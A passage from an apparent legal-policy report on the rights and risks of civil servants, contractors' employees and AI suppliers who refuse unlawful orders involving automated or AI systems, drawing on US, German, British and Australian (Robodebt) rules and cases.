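If the department dismisses or demotes the analyst for refusing, or suspends them for more than 14 days, the analyst can normally appeal within 30 days to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a tribunal for federal employment disputes, and argue that the punishment was retaliation. If the department instead moves the analyst to a worse job, the analyst has to start with the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees.

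The Special Counsel can negotiate with the department, take the case to the Board or ask the Board to suspend the punishment during the investigation. It can also decline to act, in which case the analyst has 60 days from notice of that decision to go to the Board without the Special Counsel. The analyst can also do this if 120 days pass without a decision. Rainey went to the Board himself after the Special Counsel closed his case.

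At the Board, the analyst must show that a protected refusal was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. Showing that the manager knew of the refusal and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The department must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) explains that the Board can order the department to reinstate an employee, pay lost wages and cover legal fees. An employee who loses can take the case to a federal appeals court.

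These terms suit officials who can afford to wait. Rainey lost his duties in October 2013 and lost his appeal in June 2016, and in that time nobody decided whether the order had been improper. Brookings thinks many employees comply because they cannot live without a salary until the Board reinstates them.

### Officials whom the president can reclassify

In 2026 the Trump administration took this route away from some senior civil servants. It revived a 2020 plan, once called Schedule F, for a category of career staff whom agencies can dismiss at will. The category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, covers posts that involve making, advocating or advising on policy. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the final rule in February, and in June the president signed an order covering about 8,000 high-ranking officials (Hsu, 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal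 workers*). They included officials at the defence department (Wagner, 2026, *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds*).

Section 2302 has always excluded policy-making posts, so reclassified officials lose its protection. An executive order requires agencies to write rules banning the same kinds of retaliation, and OPM's *Policy Template* suggests wording for them. The template repeats almost word for word section 2302's ban on punishing someone for refusing an illegal order, but changes who enforces it.

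| | Most career civil servants | Schedule Policy/Career staff, under the template |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for dismissal | Misconduct, poor performance or another proper cause | None needed, but the agency's policy bans retaliation |
| Who hears a retaliation claim | The Special Counsel, the Board or both | The agency's own legal office |
| Time to file | 30 days for a direct appeal to the Board | 15 business days |
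| Target for a decision | 120 days at the Board's regional offices | 60 days |
| Appeal | The full Board, then a federal appeals court | None, unless the agency reopens the case itself |

OPM (2026) defends the rule by arguing that supervisors find it very hard to remove people who perform badly or obstruct the president's directives. Its director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that an organisation cannot run if staff refuse to carry out "the lawful objectives and orders of the administration" (Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026)). That is a fair point about lawful orders, but when the dispute is over whether an order *was* lawful, the template leaves the decision to lawyers at the agency that issued the order, who may have approved it themselves. Sixty days is much faster than the Board's process, but that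 is of limited help to an employee who doubts that the decision-maker is neutral.

Most AI operators will not be in this category. An analyst who checks video labels makes no policy, and 8,000 is a small share of more than two million federal civilians. The people who decide how a system works are at greater risk. An official who drafts the rule on how long analysts must look at each label could qualify, because the administration reads the term to include people who only view or circulate unpublished policy proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). That official's objection could improve thousands of decisions, compared with the one that an analyst's objection might improve.

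Schedule Policy/Career may also grow. By August 2026, agencies were advertising jobs as in the category or planned for it (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). Unions have challenged the scheme in court.

### Whether the Board and the Special Counsel still work

Both bodies were operating in late 2026, but with long queues and much less independence from the president. The Board needs two members to issue final decisions, and it had only one from April to October 2025 after President Trump fired a Democratic member, Cathy Harris. Its administrative judges could still issue initial decisions during that time, but losing parties who asked for review had to wait.

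The Board also received 20,335 appeals in fiscal 2025, about four times the usual number and mostly over mass dismissals, while its staff shrank from 183 to 163. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Merit Systems Protection Board 101* advises employees to expect an initial decision to take six months to a year or more in many cases, and review by the full Board to take longer. The Office of Special Counsel (2026) received a record 9,820 new cases in fiscal 2025, up 57%, while its budget stayed flat.

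In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a chairman for the Board and a new Special Counsel, Charles Baldis. The Special Counsel post had been without a permanent holder since Trump fired Hampton Dellinger. The Board now has two Republican members and an empty third seat (FEDmanager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*). The Supreme Court ruled in 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that presidents can generally fire the members of independent agencies at will, and then declined to hear Harris's case (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). Civil servants who say the administration fired them for refusing an illegal order must therefore convince officials whom the president can also fire. Those officials may still decide honestly, but Congress intended the Board to be independent.

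Liz Oyer's case shows how long the wait can be. Oyer was the Justice Department's pardon attorney, a career post. In March 2025 the deputy attorney general's staff asked her to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun, which he had lost after a domestic violence conviction. She refused, and says she objected on public safety grounds (AP's *Justice Department pardon lawyer who says she was fired in dispute* (2026)). The department fired her soon afterwards, citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. She appealed to the Board, which had not ruled on her firing more than 16 months later. In June 2026 it dismissed the appeal but let her refile after at least six months, and in September she sued in federal court instead, according to Government Executive's *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement* (2026).

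Her refusal might not have qualified under section 2302(b)(9)(D) even if the Board had moved quickly. The recommendation was not binding, and it is unclear which rule she would have broken by making it. An operator who objects to an AI system because it is dangerous rather than illegal could have the same difficulty.

The Article II argument also threatens the statute. In March 2026 the Board accepted that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other "inferior officers" (officials with significant authority of their own) without restriction (Bloomberg Government, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026). The full appeals court was due to hear that case in December. In April a trial judge in New York ruled that Maurene Comey, a prosecutor whom the department fired on the same basis, could skip the Board and sue directly. The judge noted that the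 Special Counsel has "total and unfettered discretion" over which cases to pursue, so an employee who depends on that office might never reach a court (Bednar, *Maurene Comey's Firing Exposes the Limits of Thunder Basin*, 2026). An ordinary analyst is very unlikely to be an inferior officer, but a senior official who can approve or suspend an AI programme might be.

Fear may influence officials more than any of these rulings. Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that when a court barred DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, from Social Security records in 2025, many staff kept giving it access because they thought they would otherwise lose their jobs. They add that most federal employees have never heard of the Follow the Rules Act. Brookings found in 2025 that the major federal unions' websites did not describe the right to disobey, and that even some employment lawyers did not know about it.

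### Germany: object twice, then obey

Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act makes civil servants personally responsible for the legality of their official actions. They can pass that responsibility to their superiors through a procedure called remonstration, without having to prove that an instruction is unlawful.

1. An official who doubts that an order is legal must raise the doubt with their immediate superior without delay.
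2. If the superior maintains the order and the official still has doubts, the official must take them to the next superior up.
3. If that superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but no longer bears responsibility for it. The official can demand the confirmation in writing.
4. The official must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity, or if it would be a crime or a regulatory offence and the official can recognise this.

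If there is no time to reach the higher superior and delay would be dangerous, the official must act at once, subject to the same exceptions, and can ask for written confirmation afterwards.

Suppose an official in a German benefits agency thinks an algorithm is cutting payments unlawfully. The official has to object, and is protected after two objections regardless of who turns out to be right. A US civil servant with the same doubt may refuse, but loses protection if the Merit Systems Protection Board later disagrees. The German procedure, called remonstration, is very good at settling who is to blame but much worse at preventing harm, because the payments are still cut unless the superior who has to sign a confirmation reconsiders. That may happen fairly often, since people are more careful about what they sign.

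Remonstration also suits office work better than a strike cell, because two rounds of objections can fit into a week of benefit decisions but not into 90 seconds. The procedure covers only career civil servants (*Beamte*). Many people in German public offices work under ordinary employment contracts, so two colleagues who use the same system can again have different rules.

### Britain: raise it or resign

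The Civil Service Code, part of British civil servants' terms of employment, requires them to comply with the law. A civil servant who thinks an instruction conflicts with the Code can raise it with a manager or a nominated officer, and then with the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator. The department must not penalise them for doing so. If this does not settle the matter and they still feel unable to carry out the instruction, the Code tells them to resign. British civil servants have no equivalent of the American right to disobey or the German release from responsibility.

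In 2024 the FDA, a union for senior civil servants, tried to find out in advance whether officials would break the Code by carrying out removals that a court had ordered halted. The Conservative government planned to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, and its Safety of Rwanda Act said that only a minister could decide whether to comply with an emergency order from the European Court of Human Rights halting a removal. Government guidance told officials to go ahead with a removal if the minister chose to ignore the order. The FDA argued that its members would then be helping to breach international law, contrary to the Code.

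The High Court ruled against the union in July 2024. Mr Justice Chamberlain held that Parliament had given the decision to ministers, so officials who carried it out would not breach the Code. The new Labour government dropped the scheme the same month, and no official had to act on the ruling.

The union lost, but it got a ruling about two months after it began the case, before any of its members had to choose between refusing and obeying. American soldiers and civil servants can seldom get a ruling before they face that choice. A similar challenge could work for an AI system whose rules are known before it goes live, such as a benefits algorithm, but it would not help with a fault that nobody has yet discovered.

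### Robodebt: objections that stopped nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-documented case of officials running an unlawful automated system. The system, which was not AI in the modern sense, took a welfare recipient's annual earnings from tax office data, divided them by the 26 fortnights in a year, and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

Averaging worked for people with steady wages. But suppose a person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, when the person was earning nothing. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight,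 which an average could not prove.

The Department of Human Services ran the payments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers and policy staff at Social Services advised that the proposed averaging did not fit the law. Yet the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 said that no change in legislation was necessary.

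In July 2023, a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on what followed. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew Morrison wanted to pursue it.

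Several people objected once the scheme was running, but none of them stopped it. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer at Human Services, explained to Campbell in detail why the debts were wrong. The department kept the scheme going, and Taylor later retired. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in a series of 2017 cases that income averaging alone could not establish a debt. An appeal would have produced a public ruling from a higher body, but the department did not appeal and kept averaging other people's incomes. The government did not renew Carney's appointment that year.

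The national ombudsman also investigated in 2017, and the commission found that officials had misled that inquiry. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it. Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of Social Services, accepted at the commission's hearings that she had lacked the courage to speak up. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, told it the practice was unlawful.

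By then the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The government had collected around A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debts. On the figures before the commission, the scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it brought in. The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations.

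A right to refuse would not have helped the staff who processed the debts much. Australian public servants already had to follow only "lawful and reasonable" directions, but these staff were told by their managers that the scheme was lawful, and advice to the contrary was in another department's files. Someone in Taylor's position could recognise a wrong debt but had no way to prove that the whole method was illegal. And since the system generated debts automatically, an officer who refused would have spared only the people in their own queue.

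The lawyers at Social Services knew the most about the law, but nobody had ordered them to send out a debt notice, so they had no order to refuse. They gave their advice, and their superiors were free to ignore it.

Remonstration might have worked somewhat better. The German rules would have required Taylor's immediate superior, and then the next one up, to answer her, and she could have demanded the confirmation in writing. A manager asked to sign a statement that averaging was legal might well have asked a lawyer first, and the lawyers had already said it was not. But a manager could also have signed without asking, and Taylor would then have had to keep processing the debts unless she could recognise that doing so was a crime.

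Those responsible faced fairly mild consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches. Those still in the service received penalties such as fines and demotions, but Campbell had already resigned, so the commission could not discipline her.

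## What contractors' employees can refuse and at what cost

Unlike the sergeant, the contractor's employee in the ambulance case can quit on the spot, but refusing to confirm the labels and keeping the job is much harder. Contractors' staff cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and Congress wrote their main federal statutory protections for people who report wrongdoing, not for people who refuse to take part in it.

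### Who may give the order

A contractor directs its own employees, and the officer running the shift can't add a task to the contract by ordering one of them to do it. US procurement rules also forbid agencies to use "personal services contracts" unless a statute allows them. Under such a contract, government officials supervise a contractor's staff more or less continuously, as if they were government employees. The ban stops agencies from bypassing the civil service hiring laws.

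Signs that a contract has become one for personal services include staff working on government premises with government equipment, staff doing work that civil servants also do, and the government needing the work for more than a year. The analyst's job could easily show all of these. None is decisive, but if the officer also directs the analyst on each label, the arrangement starts to look like a prohibited personal services contract. The officer is supposed to tell the company what the military needs and let the company's supervisor direct the staff. This is workable for a maintenance contract but harder on a night shift, when the supervisor is asleep.

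Congress has made exceptions that let the defence department use personal services contracts for some work abroad, and for work that directly supports defence intelligence units or special operations forces. These exceptions could cover a good deal of AI-assisted targeting. Some analysts may therefore work lawfully under an officer's direct supervision, and they can't refuse an order on the ground that only their company directs them.

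Defence contracts for operations abroad include a standard clause, *Contractor Personnel Supporting U.S. Armed Forces Deployed Outside the United States* (2023), or DFARS 252.225-7040. It requires the company to make sure its staff follow the orders of the combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of a whole region or function, including orders about security, health, safety and dealings with local people. The list isn't exhaustive, so a commander could argue for wider authority. But the clause binds the company rather than the individual analyst, and it doesn't automatically give lower-ranking officers, such as captains, a combatant commander's powers.

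The same clause obliges the company to comply with the law of war and to run an effective programme to prevent its employees from violating it. A company that told an analyst to label marked ambulances as targets might therefore breach its contract. It may be best for the analyst to wake the supervisor and point out the possible breach. But the supervisor has a reason not to listen, because the contracting officer could demand the analyst's removal.

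The clause gives employees the right to leave their jobs at any time and to raise grievances without fear of reprisal. The company must post these rights in the workplace. It must also keep essential services going, so if the analyst leaves a post the company has listed as mission-essential, the company must find someone else to do the work.

### Criminal law

A contractor's employee who refuses an order is unlikely to be committing a crime. Under article 2(a)(10) of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, military law covers civilians who serve with or accompany US forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation. But the armed services' doctrine, described earlier, does not apply purely military offences to these civilians. The officer running the shift is also not obviously a civilian's "superior commissioned officer", as the disobedience offence requires.

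Courts-martial of contractors are also rare. In 2008 a court-martial in Iraq convicted Alaa Mohammad Ali, an Iraqi-Canadian interpreter who worked for a contractor, after a fight with another interpreter. The highest military court upheld the conviction in 2012, partly because Ali was not an American. It remains unclear how far the military can court-martial American civilians.

Obeying an order can be riskier for a contractor's employee than refusing it, because obeying can lead to prosecution. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act lets federal prosecutors charge people who work for or accompany the armed forces abroad with conduct that would carry more than a year in prison at home. Prosecutors used it against four guards from the security company Blackwater over the 2007 shootings in Nisour Square, Baghdad. A jury convicted them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.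 The War Crimes Act also applies to American civilians, wherever they commit the crime.

The standard clause and article 2(a)(10) do not cover an analyst at a base in Florida, and the extraterritorial act probably does not either, because the analyst works in the United States. The War Crimes Act could still apply if the analyst knowingly helped with an attack on ambulances, but prosecutors would have to prove what the analyst knew and intended.

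Unlike a soldier, who usually takes the greater legal risk by refusing an order, a contractor's employee ordinarily commits no crime by refusing and may not be able to plead superior orders after obeying. Criminal law therefore gives the employee reason to refuse, but losing the job is the more immediate worry.

### Losing the job

Most private employees in the US work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not prohibit. Many states make an exception for people who refuse to break the law. The Texas Supreme Court created that state's exception in 1985, in *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck*.

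Michael Hauck, a deckhand, said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump his boat's bilges into the water. A notice on the boat said this was illegal, and the Coast Guard confirmed it when Hauck called. The company said it had fired him for other reasons, such as refusing to swab the deck. The court let him sue, but only on narrow grounds. An employee must prove that refusing to commit an illegal act was the sole reason for the dismissal, and the act must carry criminal penalties.

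The words "sole reason" are a serious obstacle for a contractor's employee. Suppose the officer complains, the contracting officer tells the company to remove the analyst, and the company has no other vacancy. The company can then say it dismissed the analyst because the government no longer wanted them on the contract. If the military suspends the analyst's security clearance, the company can say it had no work for someone without one. Either explanation might be true, even though the analyst's refusal started the process.

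The criminal-penalty requirement also limits which refusals are protected. Refusing to knowingly forward an ambulance as a target might qualify, but refusing to ignore a testing procedure or an internal AI policy probably would not. Texas courts have also been reluctant to protect an employee who honestly but wrongly thought the act was a crime. Hauck had a notice on the boat and a Coast Guard officer on the telephone to tell him the act was illegal, but an AI operator will rarely have guidance that clear.

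Other states have broader rules. Florida, where the Hurlburt Field analysts work, protects by statute employees who object to or refuse to take part in an employer's violation of a law, rule or regulation. The analyst would still have to show that the employer committed the violation, even though the order came from an Air Force officer.

State law may not apply on the base. When a state has ceded land to the federal government, courts often apply only the state law that existed at the time of the transfer. In *Allison v. Boeing Laser Technical Services* (2012), a federal appeals court used this rule to block employment claims by a contractor's former employee at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. An analyst in Texas could likewise lose the protection of *Sabine Pilot* if the base became federal land before 1985.

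### The missing refusal clause in federal law

Two federal statutes protect contractors' employees from retaliation. 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers contractors for the defence department and NASA, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers those for most other agencies. Both protect employees who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, but neither mentions refusing an order. An analyst who refuses should therefore also explain the objection to someone entitled to receive such a disclosure, since the explanation might be protected when the refusal is not.

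A bill to fill the gap, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, passed the Senate on 29 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's summary, reproduced in Congress Docket (2025), describes protection for refusal as an addition to the existing protections. In May, The Lobby News' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025) listed the bill as waiting at the House's desk without a vote.

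The bill's text in the Congressional Record would ban retaliation for refusing an order that would require someone "to violate a law, rule, or regulation" related to a contract or grant. This is close to the wording that protects civil servants, and it has the same weakness, because it doesn't mention reasonable belief. Senator Gary Peters, who sponsored the bill, told the Senate that it would protect people who refuse to do something "that they believe is illegal," but the text appears to protect only people who turn out to be right. If Congress wants to protect people who are reasonably mistaken, it should say so in the clause.

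Under current law, a company may have an excuse for retaliating if an authorized government official gave it a direct and mandatory instruction to do so. The bill would also remove that excuse by providing that no executive branch official has authority to *request* a reprisal, and agencies could discipline officials who requested one. This matters in the ambulance case because the pressure to remove the analyst would probably start with the officer.

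It would also delete the existing exclusion for intelligence agencies. A contractor's employee at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could then gain a statutory right to refuse an illegal order, which the agency's own civil servants would still lack.

### The Energy Department's exception

Contractors run most of the Energy Department's sites, including its nuclear facilities, and their employees far outnumber the department's own. The whistleblower law for federal employees did not cover contractors' employees, so the department created a separate scheme, known as Part 708, in 1992 (Department of Energy, *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*, 2019). Part 708 explicitly protects some refusals.

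The current *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets an employee refuse to take part in an activity that they believe would violate a federal health or safety law. They can also refuse if they reasonably fear that taking part could seriously injure them, other employees or the public. The fear is reasonable if a reasonable person in the same circumstances would see a substantial risk, or if the employee lacks the training or skills to take part safely.

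The training rule could be very useful to AI operators. Suppose an AI tool at a nuclear waste site recommends opening a valve, and the technician on duty has never learned how the tool reaches its recommendations or how it fails. The technician may be unable to prove that the recommendation is wrong, but could argue under Part 708 that they lack the training to act on it safely, which is much easier to prove. None of the military or civil service rules described so far lets operators cite poor training so directly as a reason to refuse.

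The employee has to meet several conditions.

1. Before refusing, the employee must ask the employer to correct the violation or remove the danger, and the employer must decline.
2. Within 30 days of refusing, the employee must report the problem and their reasons to the employer, a higher-tier contractor, a member of Congress or a responsible government official.
3. If the employer retaliates, the employee normally has 90 days to file a complaint, not counting time spent on the company's grievance procedure. The employee must use that procedure, if there is one, before the department will take the case.

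Asking first gives the company a chance to fix the problem and keeps a refusal from coming as a complete surprise. But if the supervisor doesn't answer the phone in an emergency, the employer hasn't declined to fix the problem, so it isn't clear that the employee has met the condition.

The burdens of proof at the hearing are the same as at the Merit Systems Protection Board, so the employee need only show that the refusal probably contributed to the retaliation, which is much easier than proving it was the sole reason. The department can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages and legal costs. If the company ignores the order, the contracting officer can refuse to reimburse some of its costs or end the contract.

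The procedure is still slow. The ordinary time limits for the company's response, the referral, the investigation, the hearing and the first decision add up to about 265 days, and officials can extend them. The employee cannot complain anonymously, because the company receives a copy of the complaint. A first decision in the employee's favour can put them back at work while the company appeals, but it cannot order interim payments.

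Part 708 covers only work directly related to activities at sites that the Energy Department owns or leases. An analyst at an Air Force base could not use it, even if technicians at the same company could. It also concerns health and safety, so it would not protect an operator who thinks an AI tool is unlawfully denying people benefits.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made Part 708 lapse after a year unless the department extended it. Some other rules, including those on access to classified information, would have had five years. The department withdrew the new rule on 9 July after objections, but a companion proposal could still have the same effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Part 708's refusal provisions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August.

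| Rule | Which refusals it protects | Does an honest mistake count? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sabine Pilot*, in Texas | Refusing an act that carries criminal penalties | Probably not | Refusal must be the sole reason for dismissal |
| Current federal contractor statutes | None expressly | Only for reports, if the belief is reasonable | The worker must make a qualifying report |
| The Senate's 2026 bill | Refusing an order to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant | Probably not | The House must also pass it |
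| Part 708 | Refusing work that breaks health or safety law or could cause serious injury | Yes, but a fear of injury must be reasonable | It covers only Energy Department sites |

### Liability for obeying

A company that obeys the government may later be sued for it. The main defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.*, a 1940 Supreme Court case. The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farmland. The Court held that the company was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

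The Court explained the limits of this defence in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February 2026. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado under a federal contract. Detainees sued over two of its policies. One made them clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid them a dollar a day for other work. GEO said the government had authorised both policies. The trial judge found that the contract had not required GEO to adopt them, and GEO tried to appeal before the trial.

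The justices all agreed that GEO could not appeal yet. The majority opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, treats *Yearsley* as a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. A contractor loses the defence if it goes beyond its instructions or if the instructions themselves were illegal. The case went back to the lower courts, and GEO can raise the issue again on appeal if it loses at trial.

The ruling gives a company a practical reason to take its employee's objection seriously. If the contract requires accurate labels and the officer orally tells the analyst to confirm false ones, the company might struggle to show that it stayed within its instructions. A written instruction from the contracting officer would help the company show this, but would not make an unlawful attack lawful.

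Two months later, the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) made it easier to sue military contractors for mistakes in war zones. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan that killed five people and wounded 17. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was permanently disabled when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligence. The lower courts rejected the claim because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he was suing over.

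An AI contractor could face a similar claim if its contract required analysts to check every label against the video and the company let them skip the checks. The company could no longer defeat the claim just by showing that the mistake happened during a war. If the military had decided that analysts should accept labels above a certain confidence score, the company would have a better argument that the decision was not its own.

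Equipment suppliers have a related defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch. It applies if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers, so an AI supplier that wants this defence has a reason to disclose known flaws. But the defence generally does not cover stock products, and a general-purpose AI model that the military buys ready-made may closely resemble one.

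### The Abu Ghraib verdict

*Al Shimari v. CACI* shows how long it can take to hold a contractor responsible, and how easily the result can be lost. CACI supplied interrogators to the US military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Three Iraqi men formerly detained there sued in 2008, accusing the company of conspiring in their torture. CACI argued, among other things, that it should not be liable for its interrogators' actions because they had been working under the Army's control.

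The first jury deadlocked in 2024. Later that year a second jury found CACI liable and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million (Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026)). A federal appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026 (Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict* (2026)).

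The men had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts could not create new claims under it, which left at most claims for piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing ambassadors' rights. The men argued that CACI's conduct was comparable to piracy. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit rejected that argument in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), withdrew its earlier decision and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

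The men lost in August because the statute no longer gave them a claim. The court did not find that CACI had acted lawfully or that working under military control excused it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that other foreign victims may still try to sue under state law, and that the plaintiffs in *Cisco* are arguing that they can do so in federal court.

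These cases put more pressure on companies than on individual operators, because companies have more money to pay damages. After *Hencely*, American soldiers injured by a contractor's carelessness have a clearer route to court, while foreign civilians harmed by the same contractor have lost one of the few routes they had. A company that considers only its likely legal bills may therefore worry more about errors that hurt its own side.

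### Refusing together

Private employees who act together may gain protection that they would not have alone, whereas soldiers who refuse orders as a group risk a charge of mutiny. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars most private employers from punishing workers for acting together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not the workers have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that a company had wrongly fired seven machinists who walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

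The act is much less certain to protect people who object to what a customer does with their work. The analysts are concerned for the people in the ambulances, which is not obviously a concern about the analysts' own working conditions. The analysts would have a better case if they complained together about impossible quotas or poor training, which affect both their jobs and the accuracy of the labels. The act also excludes supervisors and self-employed contractors, and generally does not apply to work abroad.

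Employees who stay at work and take their pay but refuse tasks they object to usually lose the act's protection, because labour law treats this as a partial strike. A full strike can be lawful, although the employer may hire permanent replacements unless the dispute is about its own unfair labour practices. Analysts who keep working but decline to confirm a particular set of labels may therefore have less protection than analysts who all walk out, even though a walkout would disrupt many more legitimate tasks.

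Collective refusal can work without much help from the law, as it did at Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Nine engineers in its cloud division also refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported at the time that Google postponed the feature. Google also decided not to renew the Maven contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

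The victory was limited. Other companies took over the work, and the military kept expanding Maven. Google removed the promise about weapons from its published principles in February 2025.

Employees tried again in 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models and threatening Anthropic for refusing. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* reports that 691 Google employees and 96 OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demand. Both companies later agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for lawful purposes. At least one senior employee resigned over OpenAI's deal, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for how it had handled the deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

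A separate letter against Google's deal drew close to 600 signatures at first and later about 1,000, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5% in 2018 to around half a percent for this letter. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so.

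Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune magazine that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position and that Google had closved many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal. Competition probably mattered too, because in 2026 several rivals had already accepted similar terms, so Google's employees had less reason to think that their refusal would keep AI out of classified military systems.

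Research on software engineers suggests that these difficulties are common. Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, including military uses and surveillance. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their livelihoods or their employers had strong reasons to carry on. The researchers concluded that ethics programmes should do more to help workers build collective power, as well as teaching them to spot problems.

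The sample was small and does not show how often engineers fail. It consisted mostly of people who build systems rather than operate them, and operators may well have less power. The nine Google engineers could delay the air gap because their skills were hard to replace, but a contractor may be able to replace an operator with another trained analyst by the next shift.

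## What AI suppliers can refuse under government contracts

An AI company is harder to replace than an analyst, so its refusal ought to count for more. What it can refuse depends largely on whether it has signed a contract. Before signing, a US company can ordinarily turn the government down or reject a term, and lose only the business. After signing, it usually has to keep working even while it argues that the government is in the wrong. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, lost much more than one contract after rejecting a term that the Pentagon wanted.

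### The ordinary terms

Federal agencies buy most things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the Trump administration began to rewrite and shorten in 2025. The rewrite did not change the basic balance of power between the government and its suppliers. Under the usual stop-work clause, a contracting officer can order a supplier to stop some or all of its work for up to 90 days. The officer must then lift the order or end that work, unless both sides agree to extend the order. The government can also end a contract simply because it no longer wants the work, provided it pays for what the supplier has already done. The supplier cannot pause the work or end the contract at will.

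The standard disputes clause requires the supplier to keep performing the contract while a dispute with the government is pending. If the contracting officer tells the company behind the vehicle-labelling tool to deliver a faster version with fewer checks, and the company thinks the contract doesn't require this, it would normally have to deliver that version and file a claim for the extra cost. The contracting officer decides the claim first, and the company can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

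This is close to the old civil service rule of "obey now, grieve later". It makes more sense for companies than for civil servants, because most contract disputes are about money and a later payment can resolve them. It works badly when the company objects that the faster version will get people killed.

A supplier can stop work if the government has seriously broken the contract, for example by not paying. It can also refuse an order for work fundamentally different from what it agreed to, and no contract can oblige it to commit a crime. But like the sergeant, the supplier has to act first and find out later whether it was entitled to. If it was wrong to stop work, it has defaulted. The government can then terminate the contract, buy the work elsewhere and charge the supplier the extra cost, and the termination will count against the supplier when it bids again.

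Suppliers can protect themselves better by writing limits into the contract at the start. Agencies often buy commercial software under the seller's usual licence, as long as it is consistent with federal law, so an AI company's usage policy can become part of the contract. If the government breaks the policy, the company can generally claim money or end the contract, but it is unlikely to get a court order stopping the use.

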